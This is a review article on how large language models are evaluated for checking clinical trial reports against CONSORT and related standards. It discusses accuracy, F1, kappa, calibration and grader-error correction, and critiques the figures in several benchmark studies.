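# Accuracy and epistemic reliability in evaluating AI for clinical research compliance

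## What compliance checking in clinical research involves and how AI is scored on it

Clinical research compliance means that a study's conduct, documents and reporting meet the written rules and guidelines that apply to it. Much of the work of checking compliance involves closely comparing a document with a standard. Journal editors, ethics committees, trial sponsors and regulators all depend on these checks. Because the work is slow and requires training in trial methods, researchers have begun to test whether large language models (AI systems that read and produce text, such as GPT-5 and Gemini) can do part of it. Most of the tests count how often the model's verdict matches an expert's, which some critics consider inadequate.

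### The checks and the standards behind them

One form of compliance checking compares the published report of a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who gets which treatment, with CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what such a report should state. The 2010 version has 25 items, split into 37 sub-items. These cover, for example, how the investigators generated the random sequence, how they kept it hidden from the people enrolling patients, and any changes to the methods after the trial began. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave models the full text of a report and had them label every sub-item "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". A checker has to notice what a report omits as well as find what it states. Omissions matter because, as the statistician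 Douglas Altman put it in a line that opens the current version of CONSORT, readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

Many items also combine several requirements. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SPIRIT, the sister checklist for trial protocols (the plans that investigators write before a trial starts). One SPIRIT item covers both care after the trial and compensation for people harmed by it. A reviewer can still tick this item when a protocol mentions the care but omits the compensation. Jiang and colleagues therefore split 83 items from the two checklists into 119 narrower questions.

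To check a consent form, the checker compares it with the list of required elements and with the study protocol. The required elements include the purpose of the study, its risks and the participant's freedom to leave. Checking the conduct of a trial means comparing what happened at the hospitals with the protocol and with Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials. The checker looks, for example, for a hospital that enrolled someone who failed the eligibility criteria, or for a record that someone altered without leaving a trace. The evidence is scattered through patient records and logs. Regulatory documents need checking against their sources, so a statement about a drug's dose might be compared with the drug's approved label.

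These standards differ in force. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, describe CONSORT as "guidance to authors". It is not law, and its authority comes from the journals and editors' associations that endorse it. Jiang and colleagues point out that those endorsers do not always have a procedure for checking that a report contains what it should. 21 CFR Part 11, the US rule on electronic records and signatures, is a federal regulation. Good Clinical Practice falls between the two, because an international council of regulators and drug companies issues it as a guideline, but national law and inspectors enforce it. Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, draw on Part 11 and Good Clinical Practice to list what a consent system built on a language model would need, such as time-stamped audit trails, version control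 for models and prompts, and human oversight.

The AI literature tends to call all compliance checking in clinical research "regulatory". Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, ask whether models can assess "regulatory guideline compliance", by which they mean compliance with CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials. The loose label matters because a missed omission in a trial report leaves readers with a worse paper, whereas a missed omission in a consent form can mean that a participant never validly agreed to take part. A model's skill at checking trial reports is also weak evidence that it can check consent forms. CONSORT doesn't assess whether the investigators ran the trial well, so a report can satisfy every item while describing a poor design.

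The checklist is still important. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items, though they add that nobody can prove the endorsement caused this. The checklist was updated in 2025 and now has 30 items, seven of them new. According to the new version, the 2010 version "should no longer be used", but all three tests, by He, Jiang and Jeon and their respective colleagues, use the 2010 list. Jiang and colleagues found that their questions fully covered 12 of the 28 items they counted in the new checklist and partly covered the other 16.

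### Where language models have been tried

*Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) is a scoping review of 71 studies that appeared between January 2023 and August 2025. It places 40.8% of the studies in data analysis, 31.0% in participant recruitment, 18.3% in trial design and 5.6% in trial conduct, which leaves about three studies without a stage. Monitoring a site's adherence to its protocol and to Good Clinical Practice belongs under conduct, where the binding rules are strictest. Conduct has the fewest studies of the four stages, with only four, not all of which necessarily concern compliance.

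Validation was also uneven across the 71 studies. Thirty-two did not compare the language model with an older machine-learning method or an earlier language model. Of the 39 that did, 34 reported that the newer model performed better, which may mean that some unfavourable comparisons went unpublished. Twenty-five studies included human evaluation, and few tested the model on trials in progress or in a working trial office.

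Healthcare research more widely shows a similar pattern. Knott and colleagues cite a count of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare. Of these, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness, and 1.2%, or about six studies, measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They write that the 95.4% looked "exclusively" at accuracy, which cannot be right because the percentages add up to more than 100.

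### Scoring the verdicts

Every score starts from a reference label, the answer that the test treats as correct. Experts usually set it, and sometimes other models do. Suppose experts and a model both judge 100 checklist items, with these invented results:

| | Model: compliant | Model: non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: compliant | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Experts: non-compliant | 14 | 6 | 20 |
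| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference label, here 76 + 6 out of 100, or 82%.

Precision and recall apply to one class at a time. The model flagged ten items as non-compliant and was right about six, so its precision for that class is 0.60. The experts found twenty non-compliant items and the model caught six of them, so its recall is 0.30. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.40. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers, so high precision alone does not produce a good F1. For the compliant class, the same calculations give a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.89. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class F1 scores, 0.65, and it gives the twenty non-compliant items as much weight as the eighty compliant ones. If there is a third label, "not applicable",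 macro-F1 averages the scores of all three classes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The experts call 80% of the items compliant, the model calls 90% compliant, and they agree on 82% of items. If the model had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, it would be expected to agree with the experts on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of items. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

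These measures are all necessary because the classes are imbalanced. A model that marked every item compliant would score 80% on the same table, two points below the model that assessed the items, with a recall of zero for omissions and a kappa of zero. Real checklists can be even more imbalanced. One question from Jiang and colleagues asks whether the authors attached the informed consent form as an appendix. The answer was no for 198 of 200 articles, so a program that always answers no would be 99% accurate on that question.

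Different corrections for chance can also give very different scores. Jiang and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls much less when most answers are the same. For the table above, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is 0.31. Their automated pipeline's AC1 of 0.796 therefore cannot be compared directly with a kappa from another study.

The reference labels are also open to question. In the same project, two annotators independently judged 50 of the articles and reached a mean AC1 of 0.782. Agreement fell to 0.33 on whether the investigators had planned their adjusted analyses in advance. If a model's answer to that question differs from the label, accuracy counts it as an error, even though the label is only one defensible reading. The other 150 articles had a single annotator.

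### Scoring the confidence

A model can also give a number for how sure it is. Calibration is the match between that stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the judgments a model makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the judgments into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

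ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of judgments in bin b, N is the total number of judgments, acc_b is the fraction of judgments in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model makes 100 judgments at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half of the judgments, so the ECE is 0.10.

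That model is right 130 times in 200, or 65%. A second model that gets the same 130 right but always states 65% confidence would have a perfect ECE of zero. But its confidence scores could not be used to identify errors, because they are the same for right and wrong answers. The second model lacks discrimination, the tendency of confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

An editor with time to recheck half of the 200 judgments could choose the 100 that the overconfident model made with 60% confidence, and would find 40 of its 70 errors. With the constant model, the editor has to pick at random and can expect to find 35. The overconfident model is therefore slightly more useful to the editor, despite its worse calibration score.

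*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures discrimination by AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Ties usually count as half, so the constant model scores 0.5 and the overconfident one about 0.55. The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties, so the constant model would score 0. How ties are counted could matter for language models if they repeat a few round confidence values.

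They also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. The score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The overconfident model scores 0.245 and the constant one 0.228, so ranking by Brier score alone would put the constant model first, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and can't help identify errors.

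### Two senses of "epistemic reliability"

In philosophy of medicine, the idea behind "epistemic reliability" is that a process can justify our beliefs by dependably producing true ones, whether or not we can see how it works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version they call computational reliabilism, which holds that evidence of an algorithm's reliability justifies trusting its results, even without transparency. They argue that justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for a physician to act on it. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* uses the exact phrase in roughly this sense, for something doctors want more of before they bring AI tools into their practice.

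Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, accepts part of the argument. Medicine used aspirin for years without knowing how it worked, and demonstrated accuracy may be enough for image-based diagnosis or for low-risk treatment that a doctor can reverse. It is not enough for decisions with far-reaching effects on a patient's life, because the patient and physician need to weigh the reasons. In *The Deception of Certainty* (2022), Funer adds that a patient can ask a physician to explain a recommendation but can question an opaque system only on its track record. Funer is writing about treatment, so the argument applies only partly to compliance checking. A good track record might be enough for checking plain facts, such as whether a report names its trial registry. But deciding whether a consent form describes a risk fairly takes judgment, and an auditor who rejects the form should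 explain why.

Evaluators of AI have a narrower concern, which Rabanser and colleagues class as predictability: whether a system can detect when it is likely to fail. A checker that is right 95% of the time and reports the same confidence in every answer is a reliable process in the philosophers' sense, but its confidence doesn't help users identify the 5% it gets wrong. The word "reliability" on its own is used even more loosely. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed a different set of 71 studies, in which people rated the reliability of model answers. It found six indicators in use (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency), which did not include calibration.

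For compliance work the proposals go beyond confidence to evidence and method:

- Calibration: whether stated confidence matches the frequency of being right.
- Discrimination: whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.
- Abstention: whether the model declines to answer when the evidence does not settle the question. A definite answer where the reference label says to abstain is over-commitment.
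- Grounding: whether the source that the model cites for a claim supports it.
- Soundness of process: whether the model reached its verdict by steps that a competent auditor would accept. Matching keywords without the judgment that the standard requires is superficial compliance.
- Consistency: whether repeated runs on the same document give the same result.

Some evidence already suggests that grounding affects the verdicts themselves. Jiang and colleagues built a pipeline in which a smaller, specially trained model finds the relevant sentences and GPT-5 answers from them. It reached an F1 of 0.822, which rose to 0.893 when experts picked the sentences. F1 was only 0.476 when a language model was given the whole article, and 0.591 when the model had to find the passages itself before answering, but these two figures come from just five pairs of articles and ten questions, too small a sample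 to rely on. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a verdict without a correct supporting passage may confuse the person who has to act on it.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task five times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a checker that misses the same omission on every run gets a perfect consistency score.

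## Sixteen models checking 150 trial reports: high accuracy and missed omissions

In November 2025, He and colleagues released RCTBench, a set of trial reports with expert labels for every CONSORT sub-item, and tested sixteen language models on it. One of the two top-ranked models agreed with the experts on about four items in five. All sixteen did badly at finding required information missing from the reports, the main task for which an editor would want such a checker.

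### The test and its results

The 150 reports date from 2020 to 2025 and come from 83 journals. Ten methodologists with postgraduate training in epidemiology or biostatistics supplied the reference labels. Two of them judged each report independently against the 37 sub-items, and a senior methodologist settled their disagreements. Of the 5,550 labels, 3,868 (69.7%) are "compliant", 847 (15.3%) are "non-compliant" and 835 (15.0%) are "not applicable". The last label is for items that do not fit the trial, such as a question about blinding in a trial that had none. He et al. swap the percentages for "non-compliant" and "not applicable" in their paper. They also don't report how often the two annotators agreed, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

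The models received no worked examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with the experts on 80.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.280, and tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the highest macro-F1, 0.634. Gemini's F1 on compliant items was 0.887. On non-compliant items, the best F1 was 0.385, from GPT-5mini, and most models scored well below 0.350. GPT-4o scored 0.166. He and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be "over-calibrated" against making negative claims. This is a guess about the model's caution, because they did not measure any model's confidence and so could not assess calibration.

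An F1 of 0.385 means that precision or recall, or both, is no higher than 0.385. None of the sixteen models matched the F1 of 0.475 achieved by a rule that flags the same three items in every report without reading it. Those items are the ones most often inadequately reported: who generated the allocation sequence, enrolled the patients and assigned them (item 10, inadequate in 87.3% of reports), how the investigators concealed the allocation (item 9, 62.0%) and the dates of recruitment and follow-up (item 14a, 56.0%). The rule produces 450 flags, of which 308 are correct, out of 847 omissions in total. It has an unfair advantage because it relies on knowing which items fail most often in this set, though an experienced editor would have a fair idea of that too.

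### What 80% accuracy can hide

Take 1,000 items in roughly the proportions of RCTBench, and an invented model that gets 800 of them right:

| | Model: compliant | Model: non-compliant | Model: not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: compliant | 665 | 20 | 15 | 700 |
| Experts: non-compliant | 80 | 45 | 25 | 150 |
| Experts: not applicable | 50 | 10 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 795 | 75 | 130 | 1,000 |

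The model misses 105 of the 150 omissions (70%), but these misses lower its accuracy by only 10.5 points because omissions are a small class. A checker that always answers "compliant" misses all 150 and still scores 70%. Another model could match the first model's 80% accuracy by catching every omission but wrongly flagging 200 compliant items. An editor would use these two models quite differently, even though their accuracy is the same.

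The same imbalance inflates the F1 on compliant items. On RCTBench's labels, the checker that always answers "compliant" gets an F1 of 0.82 for that class, so Gemini-2.5-Flash's 0.887 is a modest gain. He and colleagues give no such baseline. Jiang, Ying and colleagues gave one in an earlier study of 200 trial protocols and results papers, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence*. Always choosing each question's most common answer already gave a mean F1 of 0.764, compared with 0.856 for GPT-4o.

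### Two mistakes that look like checking

He and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for their wrong answers. The most frequent mistake concerned items about whether something happened, such as changes to the methods (item 3b), interim analyses (7b) or stopping the trial (14b). When a report mentioned no such event, models tended to answer "not applicable" and give that absence as the reason. This describes the text correctly, but He and colleagues count the answer as wrong because they consider the omission itself a reporting failure. The omission does leave readers unable to tell whether nothing changed in the trial or a change went unreported.

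He and colleagues' rule is open to dispute. Item 7b in the 2010 checklist begins "When applicable". In their later dataset, Jiang and colleagues record "not reported" only for details that every trial should give. When it is unclear whether a question applies, they record "no text to assess", as they did for 87% of their results papers on the question of early stopping. If reports in RCTBench are similarly silent, a strict reading of He and colleagues' rule would make item 14b one of the most frequent failures. It is not among the top three, so its failure rate cannot exceed 56%. The difference between the two sets of trials may explain this, as may the fact that a report can satisfy item 14b just by stating that recruitment reached its target, but the annotators may not always have followed the rule either. Some of the models' "errors" may be differences of convention. The current guidance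 is more explicit in at least one place. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that authors who did not involve patients or the public in a trial should report that, with reasons.

In the other mistake, which is harder to excuse, models took a description of how the investigators generated the random sequence (item 8a) as proof that they had concealed it (item 9). A clinic can still pin a perfectly random list to the wall. A doctor who sees that the next patient will get the placebo can then hold back someone they would rather see treated, and the two groups are no longer comparable. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* cites evidence linking inadequate concealment to exaggerated treatment effects, and research suggesting that concealment matters more for preventing this bias than how the sequence is generated. Concealment, unlike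 blinding, is always possible, as *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* points out, so a report has no good reason to leave it out.

A model might confuse randomization with allocation concealment because authors can cover both in one sentence. The guideline for abstracts gives this example: "Randomization was computer-generated, with allocation concealment by opaque sequentially numbered sealed envelopes". Without the words after the comma, the sentence still sounds like good practice, but it no longer reports item 9, allocation concealment. People also find this item difficult. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) cites a study in which two trained reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.53 on it.

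These mistakes are the clearest examples of superficial compliance in the tests on trial reports. The model gives an item number and a plausible reason without making the judgment that the item requires. But He and colleagues don't count how often either mistake occurred. They also told the models to give reasons only for items judged non-compliant or not applicable, so a model that made the concealment mistake by wrongly accepting item 9 should have given no reason to analyse. They don't explain where they found the text that models "frequently cited".

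Similar mistakes turn up elsewhere. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether a paper reported the precision of its estimated effect, models sometimes accepted a confidence interval for a different number. In *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), a model and human graders scored three machine-written reports against a 28-item checklist based on TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models. The model gave a mean score of 96% and the humans 82%. They repeatedly disagreed about code offered "upon request", which the model accepted but the humans did not because they wanted a public repository. Three reports are a very small sample, but the difference is in the same direction.

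### Figures that do not fit together

Several of RCTBench's headline numbers cannot all be right, at least if He and colleagues calculated them in the way they describe.

The paper's best quoted F1 scores by class are 0.887 for compliant items (Gemini-2.5-Flash), 0.385 for non-compliant and 0.579 for not applicable, each from a different model. These average only 0.617, so Gemini-2.5-Flash cannot have the reported macro-F1 of 0.634. The precision and recall columns give an even lower maximum, because an average of F1 scores can never exceed the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. That maximum is 0.58 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and all sixteen models have a reported macro-F1 above their own maximum.

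Kappa has the opposite problem. With 69.7% of labels compliant, the agreement expected by chance cannot be above 69.7%, so an accuracy of 80.6% implies a kappa of at least (0.806 − 0.697) ÷ (1 − 0.697) = 0.36, where He and colleagues report 0.28. Even 0.36 is too generous to them, because it assumes a model that calls everything compliant, and such a model could not reach 80.6%. To get there, a model must be right on at least 10.9% of all items by giving one of the other two labels. That limits it to calling 89.1% of items compliant, and then the lowest possible kappa is about 0.46. (The invented model in the table above has a kappa of 0.52.)

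The accuracy figure may be the one that is wrong. Gemini-2.5-Flash's average recall across the three classes is 0.496, and a model with that recall could not exceed 77% accuracy even if it got every compliant item right.

One possible explanation is that He and colleagues scored each checklist item separately and then averaged the scores. An item that nearly every report satisfies can have a kappa near zero even when the model is almost always right, which would lower the average kappa. This method could also raise the macro-F1 if items with only one label across all reports counted as near-perfect. This is speculation, since they don't describe doing this.

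The ranking of the models therefore means little, especially since the top four are within 0.004 of each other on macro-F1 and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The label counts do add up, so the calculation showing that accuracy is misleading still holds, because it depends only on the labels. The best F1 on omissions is less than half the F1 on compliant items, and only a much larger error than these, in the class scores themselves, could account for that gap.

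### When silence counts as a verdict

The output format is another reason for caution about that gap. For brevity, He and colleagues told the models to list only the non-compliant and not-applicable items. Any item missing from both lists counted as compliant, so two empty lists would have scored 69.7%. A model that skipped an item gave the same answer as one that checked it and found it compliant. If the trial report had omitted that item, skipping it counted as missing the omission.

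The models also received no figures or tables, where authors often report participant flow and baseline data. This would tend to make the models flag items as missing that the experts could see. It may have lowered precision on non-compliant items, but it cannot explain why the models marked so many omissions as compliant.

The answer format may matter a good deal. *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models* (Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo) tested three chatbots on the same 37 items in February 2025, using 50 trial manuscripts as submitted to *The BMJ*. The chatbots were asked for a full table with the passage that reports each item, so skipped items were visible. ChatGPT-4o gave no decision on 4% of items, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 12% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20%. RCTBench's format would have counted all of these gaps as "compliant".

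On the items they did decide, Gemini was 93.4% accurate with a sensitivity of 97.6%, and Claude was 92.9% accurate with a sensitivity of 56.1%. Di Girolamo and colleagues do not define which answer counts as positive, but the figures are consistent only if positives make up about 15% of the items, so the positives are presumably the unreported items. If so, Gemini missed 2% of the omissions and Claude missed 44%, although their accuracy differed by only half a point. This is better evidence against relying on accuracy than anything in RCTBench, though a single person set the reference labels. It also suggests that missing omissions is not a general limitation of models, since an older Gemini model found nearly all of them.

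Research on omissions outside trial reporting helps to explain why the format might matter. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models given both an original document and a shortened copy did poorly at identifying what had been removed, a task a simple program could do. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found much the same with clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single error, and measured how often a model grader scored the flawed note lower. Across eight versions of the grader, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement and 50% to 63% when it was an omission, with 50% expected by chance. They attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the model to point at.

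Listing the facts that a note should contain and asking about each one in turn helped, while rewording the prompt did not. The best of the eight graders had caught 8.3% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, and a single prompt built on the new procedure caught 36.9% at 6.2%. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells AI evaluation, and their notes are not trial reports. But the finding is directly relevant to RCTBench, where the models had a list, CONSORT, but did not have to give a separate verdict on each item. Even the improved method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, so a better format may reduce missed omissions in RCTBench without eliminating them.

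### Could a model clear the well-reported items?

He and colleagues think the models are already useful for initial screening because they have high recall on compliant items. A model would clear the items that are obviously well reported, and human experts would spend their time on the rest.

Recall on compliant items is the wrong measure for this purpose, because a high value means only that there are few false alarms. A checker that always answers "compliant" has perfect recall on these items, but it would clear every report. An editor needs to know how many of the cleared items are really omissions. In the table of 1,000 items, the model clears 795, of which 80 (10%) are omissions, compared with 15% of all items before the scan. If experts then recheck the remaining 205 items without a mistake, they find 70 of the 150 omissions but never see the other 80. For a single report of 37 items,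 that means about 29 are cleared, including three omissions.

Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 of 0.887 on compliant items. If its recall on those items was 0.90 or higher, as it was for many of the models, the experts disagreed with 13% to 20% of the items it marked compliant. Some of those items did not apply, so wrongly marking them compliant does little harm.

The plan looks better on Di Girolamo and colleagues' results for Gemini. On the items it decided, clearing would have let through roughly six omissions out of 250, and an editor would have had to check the 221 undecided items by hand. With Claude, it would have let through nearly 100 out of about 220. The plan is therefore sound for some models, but an editor could not have used accuracy to pick the right one. Human checking is also imperfect. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients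 caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for other errors.

Clearing might also work for some items and not others. A model can safely clear the eligibility criteria if almost every report gives them, because there are then few omissions to catch. All 200 of Jiang and colleagues' articles gave inclusion criteria. Item 10, which fails in 87% of RCTBench's reports, needs a second look whatever the model answers. An editor would need item-level F1 scores to decide which items a model can be trusted to clear, but He and colleagues do not print these scores, though they name them among their outcomes.

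### Later models

He and colleagues describe their panel as the state of the art in early 2024, but it includes GPT-5 and a model with a May 2025 date in its name. Either way, the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models could do on the same reports at the end of 2026.

The closest later evidence comes from related tasks. Jiang and colleagues ran their GPT-5 pipeline in February 2026, and its overall scores were much better than those in RCTBench, though the questions and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. They also tested it as a second assessor on six articles that two people had already judged. Its agreement with the settled answers, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.684, rising to 0.763 when experts chose the passages. Agreement between the two people was 0.841.

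*Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* evaluates ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, the equivalent checklist for observational studies. Overall agreement among the models, human reviewers and the papers' own authors was 85.0%, with an AC1 of 0.826. But only 17 of the 189 manuscripts screened came with a complete and accessible checklist from their authors, and authors who fill one in properly probably report more completely than most. Their papers may contain few omissions, so 85% agreement could hide missed omissions, as 80.6% accuracy does in RCTBench. The 150 labelled reports are public, so it would be fairly cheap to run current models on them again and require a verdict and a supporting passage for all 37 items.

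## One model grading thousands of trial reports, and three models disagreeing on twenty

An editor can catch a model's mistakes on a single trial report by rereading the report, but a researcher assessing a whole literature has too many articles to reread and must infer the model's error rate from a small sample. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade 21,041 open-access trial articles published between 1966 and 2024 in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*. They concluded that the model had "accurately quantified CONSORT adherence".

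### Six decades of trial reports

The model read each article once per checklist item. Each time it gave its reasoning, a verdict of "met" or "not met" and a confidence of low, medium or high, so it could not skip an item unnoticed, as the models in RCTBench could. To choose the model, Srinivasan and colleagues tested four on 50 articles in which annotators had marked the sentences that address each of the 37 sub-items. GPT-4 was right on 84% of items and GPT-4o-mini on 81%, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.77. They chose GPT-4o-mini for its speed. They write that all four models beat an earlier system's F1 of 0.51 by at least 40 percentage points, but the gains in their table range from 23 to 38 points.

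Four authors, one clinician and three data scientists, then reviewed the model's decisions on 70 articles from the large set. They judged 81.2% correct, 10.4% partially correct and 8.4% incorrect. The discussion reports "high agreement with human experts (91.7%)", a figure that includes the partially correct decisions. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and rationale as they graded, which makes it easier to agree with the model than if they had judged the articles blind. On ten articles that two people reviewed, their kappa was 0.64.

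According to the model, articles from 1966 to 1990 met 27.3% of the items, those from the 1990s met 33.9% and those from 2010 to 2024 met 57.0%. Almost all the articles gave the scientific background (95.9%), but only 16.1% described how the investigators concealed the allocation, 2.2% said where to find the protocol and 1.6% discussed external validity, meaning whether the results apply to other patients. The share of items met ranged from 35.2% in pharmacology to 63.4% in urology and nephrology. As Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, the earliest articles predate CONSORT, which first appeared in 1996.

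These percentages leave out four items, on changes to methods (3b), changes to outcomes (6b), interim analyses (7b) and why the trial ended (14b). When an article mentioned no such event, the model tended to answer "not met", and the reviewers counted that as an error because the item did not apply. In RCTBench, He and colleagues instead treated silence on these items as a reporting failure. Including the four items would lower the 57.0% average to about 51%, because fewer than 5% of articles reported them. Srinivasan and colleagues give the same low rate as the reason that dropping the items had limited impact.

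### How a model's errors change a rate

A model that grades thousands of articles produces an apparent rate, the share of items it calls "met". How far this is from the true rate depends on two properties of the model. Sensitivity is its recall on truly reported items, and specificity is the share of truly missing items that it calls "not met". Then

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

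Take two invented models. The lenient one has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and the strict one has the reverse.

| True rate | Apparent rate, lenient model | Apparent rate, strict model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 69.0% | 44.0% |

When half the items are truly reported, both models are 82.5% accurate, yet their apparent rates are 25 points apart. A researcher therefore can't tell from accuracy alone how far an apparent rate is off, or in which direction. Both models are more reliable for trends. A true rise from 30% to 60% appears as a rise of 19.5 points with either model, because each multiplies any change by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.65. As long as that number is positive and the error rates stay constant, the apparent trend is smaller than the true one but goes in the same direction.

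A researcher who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade text. The paper adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, since both are estimated from a limited number of human labels.

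### What the correction does to the trend

Srinivasan and colleagues do not correct their rates. Their article refers readers to a supplement for performance by item, and gives no specificity and no error rates by period. If the published precision and recall are for the "met" verdict, then together with the accuracy they imply a specificity of about 0.93 on the 50 test articles. On that reading, GPT-4o-mini was a strict grader. It rarely credited a missing item, but it overlooked 23% of the items that were present, and about four in ten of its "not met" verdicts were wrong. The main failure in RCTBench was the reverse. This strictness matters for the finding that critical details are "often missing", because some of the details graded as missing may have been present.

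Correcting for these error rates puts compliance at 29% before 1990 and 71% after 2010, a much steeper rise than the published one. But the published trend uses only the model's high-confidence decisions, which were 92% accurate, and redoing the calculation with the figures for those decisions gives 18% and 55%. Even these estimates are shaky, because rounding in the published figures means the specificity behind them could be below 0.5 or as high as 0.94. The validation therefore supports a rise but leaves the current level of compliance uncertain by 15 points or more. The article's 95% confidence interval, 56.8% to 57.2%, is much narrower because it covers only the chance variation from counting a finite number of items, which is tiny with 342,873 of them.

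The correction also assumes that the model was equally good at reading articles from every period. It may not have been. Older articles don't use CONSORT's vocabulary, and many were probably scanned from paper. The counts point the same way: the trend rests on about 26 decisions per article before 1990 and 33, the full remaining checklist, after 2010. The likeliest explanation is that the confidence filter removed a fifth of the early decisions and almost none of the recent ones. (The counts need some caution, since the 886,788 decisions reported in total come to 42 per article on a list of 37.)

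The direction of the trend is probably right, because neither problem seems large enough to create the whole rise. If every missing early decision had been "met", the figure for the earliest period would be 43%, still well below 57%. Compliance could have been constant at 71% only if the model's sensitivity on early articles was about 0.35, less than half its sensitivity on the test set. An earlier analysis of 176,469 trials, which Srinivasan and colleagues cite, also found that the reporting of methods had improved.

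Smaller differences are much less reliable. Trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration met 61.1% of items and other trials 67.4%. Srinivasan and colleagues call the effect negligible, but conclude that regulatory oversight alone "does not ensure comprehensive reporting". If the model reads the style of regulated trial reports slightly less well, there may be no real difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can be badly wrong even after correction for grader error. Fiedler compared two models' accuracy on exam questions, with a third model as grader, and applied one set of grader error rates to both. In one case the corrected difference was negative with high confidence when the true difference was positive, because the grader was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's.

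Rates for single items are also uncertain because the model's overall error rates may not apply to them. They evidently don't apply to external validity, which the model credited in only 1.6% of articles. With a specificity of 0.93, it would have wrongly credited 7% of the articles that don't discuss external validity, so its specificity on that item must be at least 98.4%. Sensitivity matters more for an item credited this rarely. If the model recognised only one in ten discussions of external validity, the true rate could be as high as 16%.

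The 70 reviewed articles could have settled part of this. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, given a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an apparent rate of 30%. The reviewers judged 2,210 decisions, or roughly 350 to 760 per period, though the effective number is smaller because decisions from the same article are not independent. Srinivasan and colleagues could still have attempted a rough correction for each period if they had separated wrong "met" verdicts from wrong "not met" ones. A correction for a single item in the earliest period would have rested on only eleven articles.

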